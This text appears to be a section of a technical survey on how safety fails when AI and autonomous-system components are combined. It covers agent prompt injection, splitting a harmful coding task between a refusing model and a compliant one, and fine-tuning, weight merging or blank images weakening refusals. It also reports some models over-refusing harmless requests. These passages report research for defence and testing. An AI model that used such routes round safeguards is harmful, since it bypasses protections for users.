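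An assistant can also cause harm its owner never asked for by following instructions hidden in a web page or an email. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that such instructions can do more damage when the agent also has powerful tools. A leak from the office assistant might therefore become likely only after a third component, a web browser, is added. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, no model attempted the forbidden action in 27 trials with hidden instructions, but that is a small sample from a few models.

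Connections between agents can create similar gaps. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a program that trusts one server, which fetches content from a second. If the first server passes that content on unchecked, the program in effect trusts the second server too, although nobody decided it should.

### Misusing two models together

A person can also combine models that their developers never meant to work together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied tasks that require both skill and willingness to do harm. One was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus had the skill but refused, and never succeeded. Llama 2 70B rarely refused but lacked the skill, and succeeded in at most about 3% of attempts. Someone using both models succeeded in 43%.

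Claude did only harmless-looking work in these attempts, so it had no reason to refuse. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm in this way. In Spera's terms, skill and willingness are the two preconditions for the harm, and each model had only one of them.

Not every combination fits this pattern. Mistral 7B was already unsafe by itself, succeeding in 24% of attempts, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised this to 50%. Llama 2 13B combined with Claude 3 Opus succeeded in only 4%. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than security experts to judge success, and all these models are now old.

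The basic concern remains even though the models have changed. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) treats a person with access to both a strong, guarded model and a weaker, unguarded one as the main threat. This combination matters only while the guarded model is more capable, because otherwise a person who wanted to cause harm could use the unguarded model alone.

The maker of the guarded model cannot remove this risk by testing its own product more thoroughly, because another organisation controls the other component. Jones and colleagues recommend testing new models in combination with existing ones, and repeating the tests after release, since a later model may supply what the earlier ones lacked.

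### Adapters trained on harmless data

In Spera's model, components do not change when they are combined. A language model's safety can also fail because adding a part may change the model itself.

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Companies that adapt such a model to their own work often train an adapter, a small set of added weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies which found that this kind of training weakens refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful. One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the weights, which training on another task can overwrite. The paper notes that this is contested, because other researchers found that changes affecting safety and changes affecting skill do not separate neatly.

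Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, measured the effect in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained adapters for Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in these languages, then gave the model 291 harmful requests in each. A second model, called a guard, flagged unsafe answers. The share of Korean answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while the share in English did not detectably change.

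The guard still flagged about 18% of Korean answers after the researchers removed all the Korean data, so bad Korean examples did not cause the problem. Something specific to the training was responsible, because random weight changes of the same overall size had no detectable effect. A company that retested only in English would have found no increase in flagged answers and could have released the assistant to Korean users.

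In one training run, the guard overestimated the rise in unsafe Korean answers, putting it at 14.1 percentage points. Three native speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from the adapted model, found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One of the researchers had earlier read samples in the same way without detecting a clear rise. The share of answers to harmless Korean requests that the guard flagged was also 5.5 points higher for the adapted model, so the guard may have been reacting partly to a change in style. Developers who combine a model with a guard therefore have to retest the guard as well.

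Even training on school mathematics can weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after such training, though the losses were smaller than after training on harmful data. Nikkumbh and colleagues limited such losses with a training method designed to preserve refusals, which cut the Korean rise from 12.7 points to 4.4. Mixing several copies of the original model's refusals into the training data reduced the rise further, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

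### Merging the weights of two models

Developers can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which costs far less than training a new one. But the merged model's behaviour is not an average of the originals' behaviour, and it can lose a safeguard that both had. Suppose a toy model multiplies two weights and refuses harmful requests if the product is above 0.5. One version has weights 1 and 1, and another has −1 and −1. The product is 1 in both, so both refuse. The averaged weights are both 0, so their product is 0 and the merged version never refuses.

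Real models have billions of weights, and two models trained from the same starting point are much more alike than the two in the example. But the example shows why testing both originals is not enough to establish how a merged model will behave. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that neither original did, and that nobody can test every input.

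Merging can preserve refusals while damaging another ability. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify text. The merged models kept refusing but lost most of their ability to classify. Training for refusal had changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much as training for classification, so it dominated the averaged weights.

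A merged model can also be less safe than one of its originals but no less safe than the other. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged base models with versions of them trained to follow instructions. Scores on a test of toxic language fell towards those of the base models, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that any such merged model is inherently at least as safe as the base model. The measurements roughly support this for the two models tested, but the toy example shows that it does not hold for weight averaging in general.

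### Adding images to a language model

Developers often enable a language model to process images by connecting it to an image encoder, a program that turns a picture into numbers the model can process alongside words. The language model may have learned when to refuse requests from text-only training, so developers need to test whether it still refuses in the same cases once it receives images.

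In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests to 17 models, first as text and then with a plain white image attached. They tested five of the models with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly changed the models' readiness to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, with more refusals in ten and fewer in seven.

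Some of the changes were large. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests as text alone and 74.1% with the white image. A version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests as text alone but only 29.3% with the image. Photographs had much the same effect, but extra text of similar length mostly did not.

An image placed after a request changed how often the models refused. These models process their input from left to right, so the image could not have altered how they processed the request's words. Zhang and colleagues therefore infer that the image affects the final decision to refuse or answer.

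They say their results contradict *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which concluded from tests of ten models that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". In those tests, half the models refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests regardless of the image. Nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful image came with a harmless question. When the question was neutral, models refused more often if the image contained harmful words than if it showed a harmful scene, which also suggests that refusal depends mainly on text.

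The two findings conflict less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Li and colleagues used clearly harmful requests, where a small change in a model's readiness to refuse makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues also used harmless requests that sound risky, where the same change can reverse the decision. Both teams found that Qwen3-VL-2B refused more with a blank image. So even if text matters more than images overall, a text-only test can still give the wrong refusal rate for a model that accepts images.

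An image and a question can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 test prompts that combine the two, such as the question "Should I drink all of this?" with an image showing what "this" is. When researchers rewrote the prompts as text alone, the two models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers. As in Spera's theorem, the danger arises only from the combination, so a filter that checks the image and the text separately can miss it.

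Some models both interpret and generate images. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* that these combined models do not consistently keep the safety training of the language model inside them. The open-source ones were less safe than models that specialise in either task. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to the open-source models' design, in which the image generator works separately, making it hard for the system to refuse an unsafe request.

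### What can a certificate for one component establish?

Spera's theorem implies that a certifier cannot conclude that a system is safe merely because each component, tested alone, is unable to reach a forbidden outcome. The column on system composition in Communications of the ACM made the more general point that certificates for the parts may not carry over to the whole if the certified property is not compositional.

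Spera goes too far in writing that a system built from individually checked components has no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully people designed them. Whether there is a guarantee depends on what the individual check requires. Suppose engineers draw up one list of permitted capabilities and calculate its closure. If the closure contains nothing forbidden, any group of components that use only capabilities on the list is safe, because Spera proves that every part of a safe set is safe. Each developer can then check a component against the list without knowing anything about the others.

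However, the list may exclude useful combinations. The office assistant's list could permit opening private files or sending messages, but not both. Engineers who need both must control what passes between the tools, for example with contracts that limit what each component may send. They can also calculate the closure for a specific group of components, which permits more than a common list, but they have to recalculate it whenever the group changes.

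A component certificate is more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. In Spera's model, a component that can reach a forbidden outcome on its own makes every system containing it unsafe. Real systems allow exceptions. For example, a model that answers harmful questions may sit behind a filter that blocks the answers, and the system's safety then depends on that filter.

Evidence about a component also depends on the system in which it was used. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways. Boeing did not explain these differences to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

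It is often unclear what a downloaded AI component is. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined a random sample of 80 public adapters, and only six (7.5%) passed an audit for the base model their publishers had named. Of those that loaded, 66% did not match that model. A developer who relied on the published description could combine the wrong parts before any question of safety arose.

The common list works best for capabilities that ordinary software can grant or withhold. If the office assistant has no messaging tool and no other way to reach the outside, no instruction in a file can make it send that file to a stranger. Refusal training gives weaker assurance because it makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove the ability to give them. A certificate for a model's refusals therefore needs to state which adapter, languages and kinds of input the testers used. Evidence from Nikkumbh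 and Zhang and their colleagues suggests that changing any of these is reason to repeat the tests.

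## Which tests find failures that component tests miss?

A component test supplies an input and checks the output, so it cannot find a failure that occurs only when another component uses that output or when the system's actions change the next input. The household robot that keeps pulling back its arm would pass a test on recorded video, because the arm in a recording does not react to the planner and so never hides the cup at the wrong moment.

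Researchers often test self-driving software by replaying a recorded drive and comparing the planner's path with the human driver's. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that this leaves out the feedback between the planner's actions and the scene, so a good score may not carry over to a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. But a closed-loop test finds only the failures that its conditions trigger, so engineers also need ways to choose those conditions.

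### STPA and the "stop" command

Hazard analysis can begin before anyone has built the system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson has developed since 2004, looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not a component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* describes four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of which parts of the system control which others, and what feedback they receive.
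3. For each command, list the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or keep the system from carrying out a safe one.

In step 3, a command can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too early or too late. The table applies these four cases to the robot carrying a hot pan. The command is "halt", which the planner sends to the arm when the owner says "stop".

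| Problem with the command | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A child runs up and the owner says "stop", but the arm keeps moving | The recogniser produced "drop" |
| Given in the wrong situation | The arm halts while holding a pan of oil over a lit burner | The planner's rule for "stop" ignores where the pan is |
| Given too late | The arm halts two seconds after the owner says "stop" | The recogniser waits for a pause before producing any text |
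| Ended too early | The arm moves again while the child is still there | The arm hides the child from the camera, so the child drops off the detector's list |

Only the first cause is a wrong output from a component. Engineers then turn each example into a rule, such as "the arm must halt within half a second of the word 'stop'". Three of the rules lead directly to tests:

1. Play recordings of "stop" in kitchen noise while the arm carries a pan of cold water. The robot passes if the arm halts and the gripper stays closed, whatever text the recogniser produces.
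2. Play "stop" while someone else keeps talking, so that there is no pause. The robot passes if the arm is still within half a second.
3. After the arm has halted, put a child-sized dummy behind it, where the camera cannot see it. The robot passes if the arm stays still until the owner gives a new command.

The burner example cannot become a test yet because nobody has decided what the robot should do. Perhaps it should move the pan off the burner before halting. The analysis revealed a gap in the specification that testing the existing components would not have exposed.

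The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brake. During a landing, the wheel-speed signals may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is operating. The brake controller then wrongly treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake. The Mars Polar Lander's software similarly misinterpreted a signal that its engineers had expected.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can fail and works forwards. Three teams of seven students used each method once, on controllers for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance.

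| Method | Share of safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found about a third more requirements than failure modes and effects analysis, in about a quarter more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the shares in the first column by dividing by the total that the three methods produced, so the shares don't show how many requirements all three missed. The experiment is weak evidence about professional engineers because it had only nine team sessions and the participants were students with little experience of safety analysis.

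Language models can write a first draft of an STPA analysis. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people judged 39 of the 50 unsafe commands and 49 of the 50 accident scenarios that a model listed to be correct and useful. But the published scenarios include "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity", which is a component failure, so the high score is little evidence that the model finds interaction failures. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to software built on language models and included the developers in the diagram. One of the actions it examined was a data scientist modifying language models that call other software.

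STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend on what the analysts put in the diagram. The handbook says that such diagrams usually leave out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are to each other. An arm blocking a camera is one such relationship. An analyst might still discover it in step 4, when asking why the detector could stop detecting a child, but nothing in the diagram would suggest it.

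### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately putting errors into a component's output to see what the rest of the system does. In the image-captioner experiment, people did the reverse and replaced a component's output with a corrected one. The robot's developers could change "stop" to "drop" in the transcript and watch the gripper. They should use errors from recordings that the real recogniser transcribed wrongly. A typing error such as "stpo" would be a poor test, because recognisers usually produce real words.

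In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct perception and 9,661 in which they altered the information that the perception software passed to the driving software. In the normal runs, the car collided roughly 1% of the time, and its closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres.

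| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 | 1.85 m |
| Directions of objects rotated | 2.5 | 1.72 m |
| Vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 | 1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.8 | 1.11 m |
| Positions of objects shifted | 1.5 (may be chance) | 1.52 m |

Errors that would count the same in a detector's accuracy score could be dangerous or harmless, depending on their direction or which vehicle they affected. Rotating objects 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision to 7.2 times normal, but none of the rotations to the left had a clear effect. Missing or inventing the first vehicle in the cross traffic raised the odds to 6.1 times normal, while the same errors with the third vehicle lowered them to about a quarter of normal.

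Permanent errors raised the odds of a collision to 3.9 times normal, and intermittent errors raised them to 2.3 times normal. Errors injected with a probability of 1% or 5% did not clearly increase collisions, but those injected with a probability of 50% raised the odds to 8.5 times normal.

The distances are harder to interpret. Errors with a probability of 1% reduced the closest distance by 1.62 metres, while errors with a probability of 25% reduced it by 1.52 metres. If the errors caused the whole reduction, more frequent errors should have caused a larger one, so part of it may come from some other difference between the normal and altered runs.

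Nascimento and colleagues tested the driving software at one intersection, with errors they chose. Their results show which of those errors this software tolerates there, but not how often a real detector makes them. Fault injection also misses failures that start with errors nobody thought to inject.

### Why random noise can mislead

The simplest error to inject is a small random change, chosen separately for each frame. A system can often average out these changes, but not an error that persists across frames.

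Suppose the detector's errors in estimating a cup's position follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The planner averages ten frames, and the gripper misses if the average is more than 1.5 centimetres off. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 2/√10, or 0.63 centimetres, and the gripper misses about 2% of cups. If the same error lasts through all ten frames, averaging does not help and the gripper misses about 45%. Anyone who tests only with independent errors will conclude that the robot copes well with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres.

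Errors can also affect several objects together. Hanselmann and colleagues criticise earlier error models for adding errors to each object separately. Camera-based detectors sometimes report one car twice, at different distances along the same line of sight, and may misplace a whole group of objects. Their model therefore takes the whole scene as input.

*Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, tests the two kinds of error separately by disturbing the planner's steering and acceleration commands. In one test, the errors are independent at every step, like mechanical jitter. In the other, they last about half a second, like the effect of a crosswind, so the planner has to correct a growing deviation. Many studies still use only simple noise. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a study of learned robot controllers, acknowledges that real perception errors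 depend on the viewpoint, the object's pose and what blocks the camera.

Fault injection also works for chains of language-model calls. In his experiment, Rahman ran each consumer complaint through the chain with both damaged and complete evidence, so differences in difficulty between complaints could not distort the comparison.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Simulating a whole car for every new detector takes a lot of computation. It takes less to measure how much each detection error would change a planner's decision. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduces a metric for this called planning KL-divergence, or PKL.

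They first trained a planner on recorded driving. From a list of objects and a map, it gives a probability for each place the car might be over the next few seconds. The researchers run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's list, then measure how far apart the two forecasts are. For a forecast P based on the true objects and a forecast Q based on the detections, the difference is

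D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum covers every place x. PKL adds up these differences over the forecast times.

Suppose the planner can only drive on or stop, and with the true objects it assigns these options probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector falsely reports a vehicle in a nearby car park, the probabilities stay the same, so the difference is 0. If the false vehicle is directly ahead, the probabilities may change to 10% and 90%, and the difference is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. A standard accuracy score counts one false detection in each case.

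In real data, the worst error PKL found in a leading detector was a nonexistent vehicle reported just ahead of the car, which made the truck in front seem to be moving backwards. In the best-scoring scene, the detector reported several pedestrians who did not exist, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and would not have moved anyway.

Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which PKL and a standard score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Online workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Some of their comments suggested that they hadn't fully understood the task, and their opinions don't show which errors would cause more crashes.

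*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and standard accuracy mostly agreed on how good a detector was overall, but differed in dense traffic, at intersections and at high speed. For example, one detector had almost the same accuracy when the car was standing still (0.49) as when it was moving slowly (0.51), but its PKL, where lower is better, rose from 0.13 to 1.35.

PKL has several limitations. It assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the forecast. Its planner is not given the route, so at an intersection it may be unable to predict which way the car will turn. PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a rival score, describes a case in which detection errors made a car brake extremely abruptly. PKL barely responded to the change, while the rival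 score, which is based on the planner's own costs, responded strongly.

Testers can also choose errors that cause a crash but still get a good standard score. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searched for the plausible sequences of detector errors that harmed the planner most, and the sequences it found still had good perception scores. The search does not estimate how common such sequences are.

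### Testing combinations of settings

Some failures occur only under a particular combination of conditions, such as dim light and an old version of the detector. Kästner and colleagues observe that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the robot has ten settings, such as the lighting, the noise level, and the versions of the recogniser, detector and planner, and each setting has four values, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations.

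Combinatorial testing covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten settings with four values each form 45 pairs of settings, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 45 of them.

At least 16 tests are necessary, because any two settings have 16 combinations of values and each test covers only one. Ten settings need more than 16 tests. With only 16, each pair of values could appear only once, so each test would share its lighting level with three others, its noise level with a different three, and so on for each setting. Ten settings would therefore require 30 other tests, but there are only 15.

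Twenty-eight tests are enough to cover every pair of values among the ten settings. The developers split the settings into two groups of five and number each setting's values 1 to 4. Sixteen tests can cover all pairs within the first group. In each of these tests, the developers give every setting in the second group the same value number as its counterpart in the first. These 16 tests then cover every pair across all ten settings except those in which a setting and its counterpart have different numbers. Twelve more tests cover the remaining pairs by using one number for the whole first group and a different number for the whole second group.

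Twenty-eight randomly chosen tests would miss about 118 of the 720 pairs of values on average, because each pair would have a 16% chance of never appearing.

Pairs matter in practice. In Griffeth's study of telephone features, 20 of 28 pairs interacted. But some failures need three conditions at once. In Spera's example, every pair of agents is safe, but all three together are not. The ten settings have 7,680 triples of values. With 28 tests, at most 44% of these triples can be covered, and covering them all takes at least 64 tests.

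Combinatorial testing also covers only the listed settings and values. It would miss a failure that depends on the order of events, such as the owner saying "stop" just after the robot has let go of something, unless timing was one of the settings.

### Searching a simulator

When conditions vary continuously, as speeds and distances do, a fixed list of test values may skip the dangerous ones. A computer can search for them instead by simulating a set of situations, keeping those that came closest to a failure, changing them slightly and trying again.

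*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) applied this to two versions of a partly self-driving system from the company IEE. Each version had cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Another component resolved conflicts between their commands, such as an emergency braking command to stop and a cruise control command to keep up with the car in front. The two versions used different rules for this.

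The search varied the positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, along with the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of fog. It scored each simulation by how close it came to running each branch of the decision component's program, breaking a safety requirement, and letting one function override another in an unsafe way.

The researchers counted a failure as an interaction failure only if the full system broke a safety requirement that the responsible function met when it ran alone in the same situation. The same check would work for the household robot. If the robot hits a chair when the detector and planner run together, but the planner avoids that chair when it runs alone with correct positions, testing the planner alone would have missed the failure.

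The table gives the average number of interaction failures found in 12 hours, over 20 runs.

| What the search aimed for | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Running every branch of the program | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Running every branch and breaking safety requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, plus unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch of the decision component, which programmers often treat as a sign of thorough testing, but the first search found few of the failures. IEE's engineers examined four randomly chosen failures. They confirmed that the interactions had caused them and that nobody had known about them, and worked out how to change the rules.

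The simulations contained one other car, one pedestrian and one sign, so they could not produce a traffic jam. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several self-driving cars at once, because most existing tests include only one. A search of this kind might have found robotaxis blocking one another, as Waymo's did in San Francisco, although the simulation would also have had to include the shortage of remote workers.

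A search can also find failures that come from the simulator. *RECAST* (2026) tested one camera-based planner in scenes reconstructed from real drives. When the simulator drew the other cars in the usual way, the planner avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs. When the cars were drawn to look complete from every angle, the rate rose to 63.0%. The planner and the background were the same, so the difference came from how the simulator drew the cars. A developer who trusted the first figure might have tried to fix the planner when the main problem was the drawing of the cars. Even the higher figure may not match the rate on real roads.

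### Comparing component scores with system results

Two components with nearly the same score can produce very different systems. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) studies programs that predict the consequences of actions so that a planner can choose which action to take. In the paper's simple simulated world, a character has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The programs also predict details that are irrelevant to this task, such as a colour and the positions of two other objects.

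One predictor made errors only about the irrelevant things, and the planner reached the goal in 97% of attempts, as often as with perfect predictions. Another predictor's total error was within 1% of the first's, but most of its harmful errors were about the character, the key and the door, and the planner reached the goal in only 37% of attempts. Across 55 predictors, success had a correlation of only −0.25 with total error, but −0.84 with an error score that counted only the relevant things.

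Even relevant errors did no harm when they were small. The planner rounded each position to the nearest square, which usually removed errors of less than half a square. Reducing these errors further would improve the component's score but not the system's performance.

What is relevant depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues changed the rules so that colour showed which of two goals was safe, the predictor that made errors about colour was no longer harmless. The researchers could calculate relevance exactly because they had designed the world. When they estimated it from a learned model, the method did not work well. Developers of real robots usually have to estimate relevance this way.

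A component can also score perfectly while the system often fails. In Sim and colleagues' trial, a service robot completed only six of ten tasks, although every plan was correct. The planner could not inspect failures of perception or navigation, so it might repeat the same plan under the same conditions. Sim and colleagues suggest passing records of failed attempts back to the planner. For example, if the detector found nothing, the planner could have the robot look from another position.

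These studies do not support a general rule for calculating a system's score from a component's score. To learn how an upgrade affects the system, developers have to run it with the upgraded component.

### How many clean miles are enough?

Ten correct plans out of ten is weak evidence that a planner is reliable. A planner that fails on 12% of commands, as the best one in Sim and colleagues' larger test did, has a 28% chance of getting ten in a row right.

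In general, if a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p) to the power of n. The largest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher than 3/n, the trials would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure.

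If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. Cruise estimated a range for how often its fault would cause a dangerous event, and the more frequent end was once per 10 million miles. To rule out a rate that high, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without such an event. A hundred test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. If one event occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million miles.

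The calculation assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. After an upgrade to the detector, the old miles are evidence about a different system, and the company needs a reason to keep counting them. Miles on quiet roads are also weak evidence about how the system will perform in city centres, and a million miles without a power cut cannot show what a fleet will do during one. Simulated miles are much cheaper, but driving them without a failure only puts an upper bound on the estimated failure rate in that simulator.

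Staging rare situations can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a person ends up underneath a car once in 10 million miles, and the car stays still in 300 staged versions. Its failure rate is then probably below 1%, so it should drive off with someone underneath less than once in a billion miles. This works only if the staged versions resemble the real ones and the estimate of how often they occur is right. For situations nobody thought to stage, the company still has only its ordinary miles as evidence, unless it can prove something about the system without testing it.

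## Can contracts between components guarantee that the whole is safe?

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is safe even in situations nobody has tested. To build the proof one component at a time, they write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. The proof holds only if every component meets its contract, and the evidence that a learned component does so is usually statistical.

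### A detector that is right to within half a metre

Suppose a driverless shuttle has a detector and a planner. The argument for its safety has two steps:

1. If every position error is under 0.5 metres, the planner keeps the shuttle clear of obstacles.
2. The detector keeps every position error under 0.5 metres.

If both are true, the shuttle stays clear of obstacles. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The planner's developers can prove the first step without knowing how the detector works. If someone replaces the detector, only the second step needs new evidence.

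Comparing one component's guarantees with another's assumptions can also expose a mismatch before anyone runs the system. In the household robot that kept pulling back its arm, the detector guaranteed a list of visible objects, but the planner assumed that an object missing from the list had moved.

Contracts can depend on each other. Suppose the detector is guaranteed to meet its bound only below 30 km/h, and the planner is guaranteed to stay below 30 km/h only if the detector meets its bound. These contracts alone don't prove that either condition holds, because both could fail together. The proof works if the speed in each frame depends only on errors in earlier frames. The shuttle starts at rest, so the detector meets its bound in the first frame. That keeps the speed below 30 km/h in the second frame, so the detector meets its bound again, and so on.

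A real detector will not always meet the bound. If it meets it in 99.9% of frames, the planner's assumption fails in the other 0.1%. The chance of danger in any one frame is therefore at most 0.1%, and probably lower, since many bad frames do no harm.

A ten-minute trip at ten frames per second has 6,000 frames, of which six are bad on average. The number of trips with a bad frame depends on how the bad frames cluster.

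| How bad frames occur | Trips with at least one | Bad frames in an affected trip |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.8% | About 6, scattered |
| In runs of 60 | About 10% | Usually 6 seconds in a row |
| In whole trips | 0.1% | All 6,000 |

The 99.9% figure alone could mean that anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of trips are affected. The top row is not necessarily the most dangerous, because a planner may cope with one bad frame but not with six seconds of bad frames. The earlier example of a planner that waits for three missed frames suggests that a more useful contract would limit how long errors last.

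### Leaving the network out of the proof

Nobody can write a full specification for a learned detector, so researchers have tried two approaches that don't need one, both on the same experimental system from Boeing. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and which way it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

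The first approach is to work out what the rest of the system needs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) modelled the controller and the aircraft's movements as a finite set of states and let the network's estimates take any value. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to them. Ruling out those sequences gives the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition that still guarantees safety.

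This condition tolerates many errors. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing right. If the network wrongly reports either that it is pointing straight ahead or that it is near the centre of the taxiway, the controller still turns left. If the network makes both errors at once, the controller does not turn, which is unsafe.

The researchers divided the aircraft's direction into three bands and its position into 3 to 101 bands. As the number of position bands increased, the model of the controller and aircraft grew from 99 states to 92,709, and the condition grew from 7 states to 301. The largest case took 82 seconds on a laptop. The size of the network made no difference because the analysis did not include the network. But this proves only the first step of the argument, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet itself meets the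 condition.

### Replacing the network with probabilities

The second approach is to measure how often the network makes each kind of error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities from 11,108 labelled images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network was correct 67.5% of the time, reported "left" 30.4% of the time and reported "right" 2.1% of the time. A program then calculated the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps, up to 30 in the published example.

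The calculation is exact for the model, but it assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same. The probabilities are also estimated from a finite sample. When the researchers tried to include that uncertainty, they could not get beyond four steps in two hours of computing.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's direction correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore built a separate table for each lighting condition and analysed two consecutive stretches of 20 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

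| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of straying too far from the line |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The combined table treats the light as changing at random from one step to the next. Its result is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and just over half the correct figure for a dark one.

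Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer journeys. Suppose the chance of failure in one stretch is at most ε from any starting condition in a certain set, and that a successful stretch always ends in the same set. Then the chance of failure over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 1% and 50 stretches, the limit is 39.5%. The rule allows the light to change between stretches in any order, so it covers errors that cluster because of the light. But within each stretch the model draws a new error at every step, so neither table would represent a patch of old paint that caused the network to make errors for ten steps in a row.

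### Perception contracts

A perception contract combines features of both approaches. For each true position, it specifies the range of readings that the perception software is allowed to produce. The software's readings must fall within this range, and the system must be safe for every reading in it. Widening the range makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

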